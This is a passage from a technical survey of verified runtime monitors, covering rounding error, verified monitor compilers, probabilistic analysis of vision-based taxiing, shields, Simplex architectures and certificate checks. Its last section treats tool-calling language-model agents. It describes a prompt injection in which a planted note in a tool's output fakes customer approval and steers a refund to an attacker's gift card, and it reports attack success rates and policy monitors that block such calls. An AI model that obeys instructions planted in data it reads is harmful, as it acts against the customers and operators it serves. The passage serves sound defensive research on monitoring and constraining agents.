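Even if the C code matches its Copilot specification perfectly, a gap remains between both of them and the KeYmaera X proof, because the proof uses exact real numbers. In floating-point arithmetic, the computer rounds each result to the nearest number it can store. For example, it can't store 0.1 exactly, so it uses 3602879701896397/36028797018963968, which is very slightly larger (Titolo, 2025, *Taming floating-point rounding errors with proofs*).

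Such errors matter when the vehicle is close to the point where the monitor's decision changes. In single precision, a common format with about seven significant digits, neighbouring numbers near 98.5 are about 0.000008 apart. If the braking vehicle is at 98.500001 m, the left side of the exact rule is 98.500001 + 1 + 0.5 = 100.000001, so the monitor should refuse acceleration. But the computer stores the position as 98.5, gets exactly 100 and accepts, so the vehicle stops a thousandth of a millimetre beyond the limit.

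A rounding error of a thousandth of a millimetre is too small to worry about, but it makes the claim "x is at most 100" false, and the error can be much larger in a different program. If the program measured positions from the centre of the Earth, about 6.4 million metres away, neighbouring single-precision numbers would be half a metre apart. CopilotVerifier would not detect the problem, because the specification and the C program would round in the same way.

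The monitor can account for rounding by comparing its result with 100 − e instead of 100, where e is a calculated bound on the total rounding error. For the braking rule in single precision, with positions measured from the start of the track, a margin of 1 mm is more than enough. The monitor then rejects a few harmless accelerations near the boundary, but rounding never causes it to accept a dangerous one. A margin for sensor error can also cover rounding if it is large enough for both errors together.

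The 2025 paper *Formally Proving Invariant Systemic Properties of Control Programs Using Ghost Code* first proves a property for exact arithmetic and then adds explicit bounds on the rounding errors. NASA's PRECiSA calculates such bounds automatically and produces a proof that they are correct. A companion program, ReFlow, uses them to turn a specification over real numbers into floating-point C code, with annotations that relate the two. NASA researchers have applied these tools to the agency's definition of a safe distance between aircraft. For a switching rule proved over real numbers, this guarantee is more relevant than CopilotVerifier's, because CopilotVerifier starts from a specification that already includes the rounding.

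### Lola monitors that carry their own annotations

Lola is another stream language for monitors. *Verified Rust Monitors for Lola Specifications* (Finkbeiner, Oswald and colleagues, 2020) describes a compiler that translates Lola into Rust and adds annotations for the Viper verification toolkit. This is close to proof-carrying code, except that the compiler supplies only the claims and hints, and Viper has to find the proof.

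The compiler has to handle the same mismatch between an endless stream and a small memory, so it adds a second memory, called ghost memory, that keeps every value the monitor has received or computed. The annotations state that the real memory always agrees with the most recent part of the ghost memory, and that each new value follows from the specification. The monitor never uses the ghost memory, so engineers can delete it after the proof without changing what the monitor does.

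Finkbeiner and colleagues tested the compiler on three specifications. Generating the code took milliseconds, but verifying it took much longer.

| Monitor | Result of verification |
|---|---|
| Altitude of a drone | Succeeded, with a median time of 225 seconds over 20 runs |
| Network traffic of a server | Succeeded, with a median time of about 15 minutes over 20 runs and a maximum of nearly 90 |
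| Flight phases of a drone, original version | Found possible divisions by zero |
| Flight phases of a drone, without division | Succeeded in 4 runs, did not finish within three hours in 2, and crashed or was inconclusive in 4 |

The divisions by zero were errors in the specification, which relied on an unstated assumption about the sensor inputs. The mixed results for the corrected version came from the solver, whose running time depends on choices it makes during the search. Engineers can restart it, since one successful run is enough, but this would frustrate a team that changes its monitor every day. The finished monitors are fast. The altitude monitor needed about 6 nanoseconds per reading, compared with 438 for a program that interprets the specification while it runs.

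*Monitoring with Verified Guarantees* (2022), a later paper on Lola, addresses errors in specifications directly. It lets engineers state a monitor's assumptions and the conditions its output must satisfy, and uses a solver to check both. In aviation specifications, this exposed safety-critical errors ranging from wrong default values to faulty algorithms. A correct compiler would have carried all of these errors into the code. *An Intermediate Program Representation for Optimizing Stream-Based Languages* (2025) presents a newer compiler for RTLola, an extension of Lola with real-time features. It also produces Rust, but the reported improvements are in speed, not verification.

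### VeriMon and monitors written in a theorem prover

In *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, Schneider, Basin and colleagues proved the algorithm of the monitor VeriMon correct in the theorem prover Isabelle and generated the executable program from the same development. The program reads a specification as input, so one proof covers every specification it accepts. The specifications can combine data with time limits, for example "whenever the monitor refuses a command from a vehicle, that vehicle brakes within one second".

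When the specification language gains new features, the proof must be extended to cover them. The extension VeriMon+ made the algorithm faster and its language more expressive. *Verified First-Order Monitoring with Recursive Rules* (2022) later added rules that can refer to themselves and extended the proof to cover them.

VeriMon's generated code is in OCaml, which is difficult to run on the small computers inside vehicles. *Verified Online Monitoring for MTL with Lattice-based Semantics* mentions this drawback for a similar verified monitor and suggests using that monitor during development instead. One such use is differential testing, in which engineers give the same inputs to a verified and an unverified monitor and compare their outputs. *A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic* reports that differential testing with VeriMon+ revealed previously unknown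 bugs in MonPoly, the efficient but unverified tool whose algorithm VeriMon is based on. For the braking vehicle, Copilot would be a better onboard monitor, and VeriMon could check recordings of its decisions.

Isabelle's public archive contains a February 2026 version of the original proof, *Formalization of a Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Schneider and Traytel, 2026). WhyMon, an unverified tool from the same research area, gives a proof for each of its verdicts, and a small verified program checks that proof. This applies the idea of translation validation to individual verdicts instead of compiled programs. *A Verified Proof Checker for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* describes the checker, which gained support for regular expressions in February 2025.

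Recent projects use the theorem prover Lean, which is also a programming language. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) presents a Lean monitor for robots that work beside people. The monitor compares distance, speed and force with fixed limits and chooses the mildest response that its safety policy allows, from letting the robot continue to triggering an emergency stop. The proofs are about the same definitions that the computer runs, so there is no separate implementation to check against them. Rashid leaves the number format open, which works because the monitor mainly compares values and so does little rounding. The braking rule adds and squares its inputs, so a Lean version would still need a bound on rounding error. Lean's compiler must also work correctly, and the proofs do not cover how sensor readings reach the monitor.

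*FCP* (2026) shows why testing the code is still worthwhile after a proof. Its compiler produces monitors in Verilog, a language for designing circuits, and 84 theorems in Lean support its correctness. But the theorems about the circuits apply to a Lean transcription of the circuits, not to the Verilog itself. The developers therefore simulated the Verilog and compared it with the intended behaviour over about 1.7 million cycles, which exposed three defects in the compiler. After they fixed these, the Verilog matched the intended behaviour in every cycle. To test the comparison's sensitivity, they altered the Verilog. The comparison detected 1,436 of 1,840 alterations, but only 14 of 120 for readings that consist of text.

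## Probabilistic guarantees and checks made during operation

So far, the monitor has received the vehicle's position exactly or to within a fixed error. When a neural network estimates the position from camera images, the error may have no such limit. The estimate can be right to within centimetres for a thousand images and wrong by 20 m for the next, so nobody can prove that a monitor relying on it never lets the vehicle past 100 m. Engineers can still calculate how likely the vehicle is to pass that point.

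### From error rates to the chance of a violation

A probabilistic model checker computes the probability that a system reaches a bad state. Its model gives a probability for each step from one state to the next. To get these probabilities for a vision network, engineers run the network on images for which they know the true state and count its outputs. They record the counts in a confusion matrix, which has one row for each true state and one column for each output.

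Suppose the braking vehicle's monitor uses the repaired switching rule but gets the position from a network that reads camera images. The vehicle stands at 97.5 m. Every two seconds, the learned controller proposes to accelerate for one second and brake for the next, which would move the vehicle forward 1.5 m. The monitor should accept this at 97.5 m and refuse it at 99 m. In 1,000 test images from 97.5 m, the network placed the vehicle too far forward 100 times, and in those cases the monitor would refuse a harmless move. In 1,000 images from 99 m, it placed the vehicle too far back 20 times, and the monitor would then accept a move that ends at 100.5 m.

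| Position now | 97.5 m next | 99 m next | 100.5 m next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5 m | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 99 m | 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 100.5 m | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After one proposal, the vehicle is at 99 m with probability 0.9. The second proposal takes it past the limit with probability 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018. The probability that the vehicle is at 99 m is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.972, so the total risk after the third proposal is 0.018 + 0.972 × 0.02, or about 3.7%. After 36 proposals, which take 72 seconds, the total risk is more than 50%. A risk figure is therefore of little use unless the length of time it covers is also given.

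The calculation also treats every image as an independent sample, although a stationary camera records almost the same scene each time. If the network always misreads 2% of scenes, the vehicle passes the limit in about 2% of cases, however long it waits. In other systems, persistent errors increase the risk. If an accident requires three wrong readings in a row and each has a probability of 10%, the risk is 0.1% when errors are independent but could be as high as 10% when they persist.

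### The TaxiNet analysis

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to TaxiNet, the network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway. The model replaces the camera and the network with confusion matrices from 11,108 images, and divides the sideways position into five classes and the heading into left, straight and right. The model checker PRISM then computes the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or exceeds the 35-degree limit on its heading within a given number of moves.

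When the aircraft pointed straight ahead, TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in only 67.5% of images and as left in 30.4%. A single error does little harm, because the controller may correct it after the next image. Almost all the danger in the first two moves comes from one sequence of errors. The aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, but the network reads its heading as left, so the controller steers right. The aircraft is now right of the line and pointing right. If the network then reads it as centred and pointing left, the controller steers right again and the aircraft turns too far. The probability of this sequence is 0.842 × 0.304 × 0.339 × 0.107, or 0.93%, where 0.842 is the chance that the network first reads the position correctly.

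The researchers added a run-time guard that checks the network's internal values against rules extracted from a separate set of 5,554 images. Whenever an image in that set matched a rule, the network's estimate was wrong by more than 1 m or 5 degrees. During operation, the system discards any image that matches a rule and takes another. After ten failures in a row, it aborts. The last row of the table was calculated by hand from the published model.

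| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Test images used | 11,108 | 9,125 |
| Position classified correctly | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Heading classified correctly | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Chance of turning too far within two moves | 0.98% | 0.43% |

The guard rejects 17.9% of images. Low sun or a dirty lens would probably cause many rejections together, so ten in a row is probably more likely than the figure of about 3 in 100 million that assumes independent rejections.

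PRISM can analyse 30 moves in less than a tenth of a second. Calculating how far sampling error in the matrices could change the answer was much harder. FACT, the tool for this, could not get beyond four moves in two hours, even though the researchers had left out every kind of misreading that never occurred in the test images. Such misreadings can still happen. For example, TaxiNet never read "left" as "right" in 2,101 images, but this only shows, at 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 0.14%.

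### When errors in use differ from those in the test

The risk figures hold only if the network's error rates in use match the rates engineers measured. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports separate counts for TaxiNet in bright and dark conditions. When the aircraft was centred and pointing straight, the network recognized this in 964 bright images and mistook it for one particular wrong heading in 44. In dark images, it was right in 499 and made the same mistake in 621, so a risk calculated from the bright images would not hold in the dark.

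*SAVER* (2024) tests TaxiNet with random noise in every image pixel. The aircraft started 5 m off the centreline and had 100 m of taxiway to get within 1 m of it. Its probability of doing so was below the required 90%.

Engineers can give the model checker a range for each probability and have it compute the worst case. In the creeping example, 20 errors in 1,000 images are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate between 1.2% and 3.1%. With such ranges for both error rates, the risk after three proposals is at most 5.8%, instead of 3.7%. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, build models of this kind that provably err on the side of caution. They tested these models on automatic braking in a driving simulator, with YOLO11 as the object detector. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based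 Autonomy* (2025) also uses ranges to overestimate what a vision-based system might do. But ranges computed from a sample of bright images account only for the sample's limited size, so they may not hold in the dark.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of change after testing. A new controller may take the aircraft into states it rarely visited before. This changes how often each row of the confusion matrix applies, but not the error rates within the row, so the model stays valid. New weather or lighting changes the error rates themselves, and the model's ranges for those rates help only if they are wide enough to include the new values.

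Their shield tracks the probability of each state, given all the actions and readings so far. Suppose the creeping vehicle is equally likely to be at 97.5 m and at 99 m, and the camera reading then indicates that it may move. The chance that it is at 99 m is 0.02/(0.90 + 0.02), or 2.2%, with the measured error rates, and 3.4% with the least favourable rates in the ranges. A shield that requires a 97% probability that an action is safe would therefore allow the move if it used the measured rates but block it if it used the ranges.

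If the true error rates lie within the ranges, every action the shield accepts meets a stated minimum probability of safety over a limited number of steps. The designer chooses how confident to be that the ranges contain the true rates. In tests on four problems, including TaxiNet, the full method was practical only for the smaller models. A faster version that samples possible probabilities could handle larger models, but it doesn't provide the guarantee.

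### Shields that allow some risk

The non-probabilistic shields described earlier block every action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. In a windy city, that may leave a delivery drone with almost no permitted actions. Ideally, a shield would keep the total risk below a limit and never interfere with a controller that already respects the limit. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can always do both.

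In their counterexample, the system takes one of two branches with equal probability. Each branch has a safe action and a fatal one, and the limit on total risk is 50%. A controller that takes the fatal action only on the left branch stays within the limit, and so does one that takes it only on the right. A shield that interferes with neither controller must allow both fatal actions. It then also allows a controller that takes the fatal action on both branches and always fails. The shield can't distinguish these controllers because it observes only one branch in each run.

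An optimistic shield assumes that the controller would have acted as safely as possible on the branches it did not visit. It never blocks an acceptable controller, but the total risk can exceed the limit. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those branches, which keeps the risk within the limit but blocks many acceptable actions. Heck and colleagues also construct shields that divide the allowed risk between branches in advance, for example by allowing the fatal action on the left branch only. The construction starts from a very cautious shield and goes through logged decisions one by one, allowing a decision only if even the worst controller the shield would then accept stays within the limit.

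A shield can also learn these permissions while the system operates, but it may add them only between runs. If it added them during a run, it could allow the fatal action on whichever side the system went to.

In one test, a simulated delivery drone ignored safety and the limit on the risk was 20%.

| Shield | Risk of a violation | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Blocks all avoidable risk | 0% | 20.7% |
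| Built during operation | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Built from logs | 20.0% | 65.6% |

For a drone that chose its actions at random, the new shields allowed no more actions than the strict one. Each shield could check at least about 700 actions a second. The guarantee requires the exact probability of every transition, which engineers rarely know for a real drone.

### Monitors built from learned Markov models

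In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) learn the probabilities from simulated runs. They use a hidden Markov model, in which the monitor receives observations, such as a noisy estimate of another vehicle's position, but not the true state. Each transition probability has a range that starts almost as wide as possible and shrinks as data arrive. For example, if a starting range of 0.01 to 0.99 is given the weight of 10 observations and the transition occurs in 18 of the next 90, the range narrows to about 0.18 to 0.28.

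During operation, the monitor considers every model within the ranges and reports the highest risk of a violation in the next steps. To use data efficiently, the learning procedure looks for observation sequences where the highest and lowest risks are far apart and simulates more runs in those situations.

In one benchmark, a robot has to avoid another robot. A monitor with a single learned value for each probability underestimated the risk in almost half the test sequences, while a monitor with a range for each probability almost always overestimated it. On a larger version with 2,161 states, learning took about 110 seconds, and each risk estimate took 20 milliseconds, compared with 1.8 milliseconds for the single-value monitor. In the two largest benchmarks, an aircraft lands while vehicles cross the runway. One did not finish within 12 hours, and the estimates on the other were far from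 the correct values.

The monitor is guaranteed to be cautious only if the true probabilities lie within the learned ranges. The ranges provably converge to the true values, assuming unlimited data and a model with the right set of states.

### Finding a safe continuation before each action

Engineers can also avoid probabilities by limiting each proof to the plant's current situation, which the monitor checks using a model of how the plant moves. The black-box Simplex architecture, which Mehmood and colleagues proposed in 2021, works this way. It repeats four steps in every control cycle.

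1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. A fallback controller, which nobody has proved correct, adds a sequence of commands to follow it.
3. The monitor simulates the whole sequence. If the plant stays safe throughout and can remain safe forever afterwards, the monitor stores the sequence as its new plan. Otherwise, it keeps the old plan.
4. The plant carries out the next command in the stored plan.

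In the braking example, the vehicle is at 49 m and moving at 14 m/s after seven seconds. A plan to accelerate for one second and then brake ends at 96 m, so the monitor stores it and the vehicle accelerates. A second later, a new plan of the same kind would end at 121.5 m, so the monitor rejects it and continues with the old plan, whose next command is to brake. The vehicle stops at 96 m, the same point as under the repaired switching rule, without anyone having to derive that rule.

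The proof is a short induction. The first plan is safe, and the monitor replaces a safe plan only with another safe one, so the plant always has a safe plan to follow. This holds even if both controllers are faulty or the check takes too long. Engineers must supply the first plan, an accurate model and a test for states that are safe forever, such as standing still. Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the monitor never intervenes if the learned controller always leaves a safe plan available, the fallback controller always finds one and the monitor always recognizes it.

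If sensor errors or wind affect the plant, the monitor cannot rely on a single simulation and must compute a set that contains every state the plant could reach under the plan. This is called online reachability. For seven simulated robots with 28 state variables in total, it took about 1.5 milliseconds with uncertain starting states and 2 milliseconds with continual disturbances. It was this fast because the robots' equations of motion are linear and the set only has to cover one sequence of commands from one small region.

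In the F-16 simulations mentioned earlier, the aircraft flew towards each other across a circle, and the black-box monitor required a separation of 1,500 feet.

| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, black-box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, both versions were safe. The smaller distance is the better result here, because it means that the aircraft made smaller detours.

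The simulations ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. If one processor had to simulate all 15, it could simulate only about 7 seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions. If a check is late, the aircraft safely continue with their stored plan. But the first plan is to fly in circles, so aircraft whose checks were always late would never reach their destinations.

### Checking a neural certificate a short way ahead

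A certificate makes it possible to check safety without knowing the future commands. The function V that a neural network computed for the docking spacecraft was one example. For the function B used here, high values are safe. B must be at least zero in every starting state, negative in every unsafe state, and unable to fall below zero as the plant moves. For a vehicle that only brakes, B = 100 − x − v²/8 is a certificate.

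If a neural network computes B, checking these conditions for every state can take too long. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) ran this check for a satellite approaching another. It took 50 seconds for a network with two layers of 8 units and 253 seconds for one with four such layers. For eight layers of 16 units, it did not finish in two hours.

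Their monitor checks the certificate only around states the satellite could soon reach. At each step, it uses the known limits on thrust to compute a region containing every state the satellite could reach within a set time. If this region contains no unsafe state, the monitor makes no further checks. Otherwise, it searches between the current state and an unsafe one for a point where B is zero. A ReLU network divides the states into pieces on which B is linear, which makes the conditions easy to check on each piece. The monitor checks the piece around that point, then neighbouring pieces along the boundary. If any piece fails, a fallback takes over.

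If the braking vehicle needs up to 4 seconds to stop and the monitor reads its state every 0.1 seconds, each check must finish within 0.1 seconds and cover the next 4.2 seconds. The extra 0.2 seconds are needed because a result can be 0.1 seconds old when it arrives and must remain valid for another 0.1 seconds, until the next one.

With the eight-layer network, the monitor found faults in the certificate in 5 of 323 runs when it checked 4 seconds ahead, and in 164 when it checked 20 seconds ahead. The average check took less than 16 milliseconds, within the 100-millisecond control interval. A fault means the certificate fails somewhere the satellite could go, even if the satellite never goes there. If the satellite is already close to the edge of the safe region when the alarm comes, it may be impossible to save.

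### Testing a certificate by betting against it

The monitoring method in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) needs only the plant's measured states, not a model of the plant. Each certificate is a function B of the state of a plant with random disturbances, and low values of B are safe. B must never be negative, must be at least 1 in unsafe states, and must not rise on average from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the starting value of B.

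The last condition is the one most likely to fail when conditions change. To test it, the monitor places imaginary bets that B will rise. It starts with a capital of 1 and chooses a stake λ before each step, based on recent changes in B. After the step, it multiplies the capital by

1 + λ × (new B − old B).

With B at 0.2 and a stake of 5, a rise to 0.25 multiplies the capital by 1.25, and a fall to 0.15 multiplies it by 0.75. If the certificate is valid, no choice of stakes increases the capital on average, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5% per run. This is therefore also the maximum false-alarm probability for an alarm set at 20. The bound holds even if engineers watch the capital continuously and stop the run whenever they like, which would invalidate many ordinary statistical tests.

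In one experiment, a large vision-language-action model controlled a robot arm that had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or place a bottle on a rack. During these tasks, the researchers introduced faults such as reversing the arm's movement commands. An alarm stopped the arm.

| Outcome of 180 runs with faults | No monitor | Stop at the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Arm left its permitted workspace | 83 | 19 |
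| Task completed | 12 | 10 |

Evaluating the certificate and updating the bet took 0.43 milliseconds per step, and none of the fault-free runs set off an alarm. However, to catch faults sooner, the researchers had lowered the alarm threshold early in each run, which raised the limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With the standard threshold, the arm left its workspace in 40 runs, in some cases within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm.

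The guarantee limits false alarms, but not missed dangers. An alarm also doesn't necessarily mean danger. In a benchmark with an added disturbance, the certificate was no longer valid and the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, but none of them became unsafe.

### Comparing the guarantees

| Method | What is proved | Over which states | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic model checking | The probability of a violation within a given time | All states of the model | Errors in use match those in the test |
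| Probabilistic shield that shares out risk | The total risk stays below a limit | All states of the model | The model's probabilities are exact |
| Learned Markov monitor | The risk estimate is cautious | All states of the learned model | The true probabilities lie within the learned ranges |
| Black-box Simplex | No violation, for unlimited time | States reachable under the stored plan | The model is accurate and the first plan is safe |
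| Local certificate check | The certificate holds for a short time ahead | States reachable in that time | The model is accurate and the check finishes in time |
| Betting test | False alarms stay below a chosen rate | States the plant actually visits | The state measurements are correct |

Black-box Simplex gives the strongest guarantee, but it requires a measurement of the plant's state that is accurate to within a fixed error. A camera that occasionally misplaces the braking vehicle by 20 m would invalidate the guarantee. Adding a wheel sensor with a known maximum error would help that vehicle more than refining the risk estimate, because it would make the ordinary proof possible again. An aircraft that has to follow a painted line may have no such alternative, in which case its engineers have to test the network in every condition they intend to allow.

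## Verified policies for language-model agents that call tools

A learned controller can also be a language model. Companies connect language models to tools, which are functions that look up an order, issue a refund or delete a file. A model that carries out tasks by calling tools is called an agent. Like the network in a car, the model is too complex to prove safe. It is also open to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the emails, web pages or database notes that the model reads, and the model may follow them.

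Engineers can place a monitor between the model and its tools, as in a Simplex architecture. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as a black box that may attempt any action, just as the claim about the braking vehicle holds whatever command the network proposes.

| Part | Braking vehicle | Customer-service agent |
|---|---|---|
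| Learned controller | Neural network | Language model |
| Action | Accelerate or brake | Tool call, such as a refund |
| State | Position and speed | Company records and the history of calls and approvals |
| Switching rule | The vehicle can still stop in time | The policy allows the call |
| Fallback | Full braking | Refusal |

Refusing a tool call is much simpler than braking a vehicle. A refused refund leaves the records unchanged, so engineers don't need equations of motion or a recoverable region. However, a refusal cannot satisfy a rule that requires action, such as a deadline for paying a refund. Other parts of the problem are harder, because an agent may have dozens of tools, some of which can run any program, and its policy usually starts as several pages of prose.

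### One retail exchange

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a customer wants to exchange an item, which leaves a price difference to settle. A note planted in a tool's output falsely states that the customer has approved the exchange and directs the agent to use an attacker's gift card. Without a monitor, the agent makes the call without asking the customer.

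Sankar and colleagues' monitor, LeanGuard, intercepts the call before it reaches the shop's system. It takes a snapshot of the shop's database and reads its own log of earlier events. Text in a tool's output never counts as evidence, so the planted note cannot establish that the customer approved anything.

LeanGuard then applies three kinds of rules. A permit authorizes a type of call, a requirement adds a condition, and a forbid blocks a call outright. The decision is

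allow ⇔ (some permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no forbid holds) ∧ (no rule produced an error),

where only the rules that apply to the call count. For the exchange, the main checks come out as follows.

| Rule | First proposal | After the customer confirms |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may use the exchange tool | Met | Met |
| The customer has logged in and owns the order | Met | Met |
| The agent has read the order's status | Met | Met |
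| The shop has delivered the order and not yet exchanged it | Met | Met |
| The payment method is on the customer's account | Not met | Met |
| The customer has confirmed this exact exchange | Not met | Met |
| Decision | Deny | Allow |

The denial includes the failed rules and a hint to ask the customer. The customer confirms on a separate, trusted screen. This confirmation is valid only once and only for this exchange, so the agent cannot reuse it for a different item or card. The agent then repeats the call with a payment method from the account, and LeanGuard allows it.

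LeanGuard logs an allowed call before the tool runs, because an agent can make several calls at once. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) illustrates the risk of waiting until calls finish. In its example, a policy caps total transfers at $5,000, and an agent requests three $2,000 transfers at once. If the policy adds up only completed transfers, the total is still zero at each check and all three go through. Adding up requested transfers instead would block the third. The faulty policy does not account for what accepted calls are about to do, and neither did the first switching rule for the braking vehicle.

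### Missing evidence and the soundness theorem

A missing record can cause a rule to allow an action it should deny. Suppose a rule requires that the shop has not already exchanged the order, and the database returns no information about exchanges. A program that treats "already exchanged" as false when the record is missing could allow a second exchange. LeanGuard treats the missing record as an error, and any error in a relevant rule leads to a denial.

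Some rules depend on the sequence of events. LeanGuard has operators for whether a condition held at the previous relevant event, has held at least once, or has held continuously since some event. For example, the requirement that the agent has read an order's status can be met only by an earlier event concerning that order.

Sankar and colleagues defined the meaning of these rules separately from the program that evaluates them. They used linear temporal logic, whose operators usually describe the future, as in "p eventually happens". LeanGuard's rules describe the past, so the definition applies these operators to the history in reverse order, newest event first. "p happened at some point in the past" then becomes "p eventually happens" in the reversed history.

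They proved in the theorem prover Lean that, for every policy and history, the evaluator returns true exactly when the history satisfies this definition. So any call LeanGuard allows satisfies the policy as defined in temporal logic. Lean checks the proofs when engineers build the policy, so LeanGuard doesn't have to construct a proof for each call.

The theorem guarantees that LeanGuard applies the policy correctly, provided that the evidence is accurate and every call that matters passes through the monitor. It would also hold for a policy that permits every refund, so it does not show that the policy itself is sound.

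### What the monitor prevented and what it cost

Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen language models on 278 simulated customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms. Without a monitor, the models made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed records. The true number may be higher because the recordings don't show whether the customer had consented. A monitor that looked only at the current call and records would miss 17 of the 33, because they broke a rule about the order of events.

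No forbidden call ran with LeanGuard, because it runs only the calls allowed by the same policy that defines which calls are forbidden. For a more independent measure, a language model judged the runs against the original prose policy and flagged violations in 9.7% of runs without a monitor and 6.5% with one.

The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without a monitor. With one, they completed 68.9% when they were told only that a denied call had not run, and 70.9% when they were given the failed rules and a hint. The smaller drop could be due to chance, but it combines a larger fall in retail, from 73.9% to 66.0%, with slight gains in the other two areas.

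A second benchmark, DTap, tests agents with prompt injections, which arrive either in the user's messages (direct) or in data the agent reads (indirect). For this benchmark, LeanGuard ran in a read-only deployment, where agents could look up customers' records but were not authorized to change anything.

| Success rate | Without monitor | With LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks | 57.9% | 5.9% |
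| Indirect attacks | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Benign tasks | 53.1% | 12.5% |
| Direct attacks, telecoms only | 55.1% | 2.4% |
| Benign tasks, telecoms only | 75.1% | 75.3% |

Most of the benign tasks that agents could no longer complete needed an action that the deployment ruled out, such as making a booking, placing a trade or registering a patient. The low attack rates therefore overstate the protection that a more useful policy would give, because a policy that allows bookings also lets attackers misuse them. Telecoms avoided losing benign tasks because its tasks rarely require changes to records.

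In all 289 attacks that still succeeded, LeanGuard allowed no call that changed anything. The harm was in what the agent wrote, such as a wrong bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis, which a monitor that checks only tool calls cannot prevent.

Lean can also search for a permitted version of a refused call. Of 252 calls denied because of a wrong value, it found an alternative for 88 and proved it was allowed, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most of these alternatives sent a refund to the original payment method instead of another one. The search ran on recordings, and LeanGuard does not yet use it while agents work.

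### Turning prose into rules

The braking vehicle has a one-line safety property, x ≤ 100, while LeanGuard's customer-service policies have 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean. A language model drafted the rules from prose, and people corrected them by hand. The rules cover only the parts of the prose that a check on tool calls can enforce. For example, no rule prohibits transferring a customer to a human too early, which was one of the violations the judge flagged.

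Rules drafted by language models contain many errors. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a model extract rules from an airline policy and a retail policy. Simple checks against the list of tools found structural defects in 37% of the candidate airline rules and 13% of the retail ones. The retail policy required the agent to authenticate the user first. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so every tool would have stayed blocked. NOMOS repaired the rule by exempting those two tools. But its checks examine one rule at a time, so they would miss two rules that each block the tool needed to satisfy the other.

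A well-formed rule can also have the wrong meaning. A telecoms policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The extracted rule prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time they are appropriate. Replaying recorded conversations against the rule exposed the error, because the rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

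A rule that blocks too little can go unnoticed because, unlike an overly strict one, it doesn't attract complaints. In a simulated Slack workspace, a rule meant to block unknown recipients never blocked anything because it read a field that the guarded tool didn't have. Attacks got through in 15 of 105 tests. The repaired rule stopped all of them, but success on benign tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

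No tool can prove that the rules match the written policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes that the two should agree on every decision in every state the system can reach, but notes that nobody can check this directly because natural language is ambiguous. *PolicyBank* (2026) points out that the written policy can also differ from the one the organization needs, so even a perfect translation may not be enough.

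### Proving that a policy prevents what it should

Engineers can, however, state a few short properties that the policy must guarantee and prove that it does. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that run arbitrary commands on a computer. Its monitor runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, observes its effects, and keeps the changes only if the policy allows them. The monitor also labels sensitive data and copies the label whenever a command copies the data. One property states that secret data never enters the agent's working memory. A language model tries either to prove such a property in Lean, using induction to cover histories of any length, or to find a sequence of allowed actions that violates it. Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of a policy with 24 rules. Such a system does not observe some effects of a command,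 and the proofs do not cover those effects.

Commercial tools do not yet offer automated analysis of rules that depend on past events. Dogwood, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) released in 2026, supports such rules. An example in AWS's *Temporal policies* permits a sale of shares only if someone approved the sale of the same number of the same shares within the past hour. But according to InfoQ, the automated analysis available for Cedar, the simpler language that Dogwood extends, does not work on these rules.

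### False alarms when the history is incomplete

Even a correct policy can be checked only if the events it refers to are recorded. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this information existing recordings of agents contain. They wrote five general rules in temporal logic, each requiring approval before one type of risky action, such as deleting data or sending money. They then replayed recorded runs through the monitor MonPoly, without running any agents.

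| Recorded runs | Share in which a rule was violated |
|---|---|
| 483 attacks from the STAC benchmark | 71.8% |
| 1,931 successful attacks from AgentDojo | 70.1% |
| 123 benign runs from AgentDojo | 29.3% |

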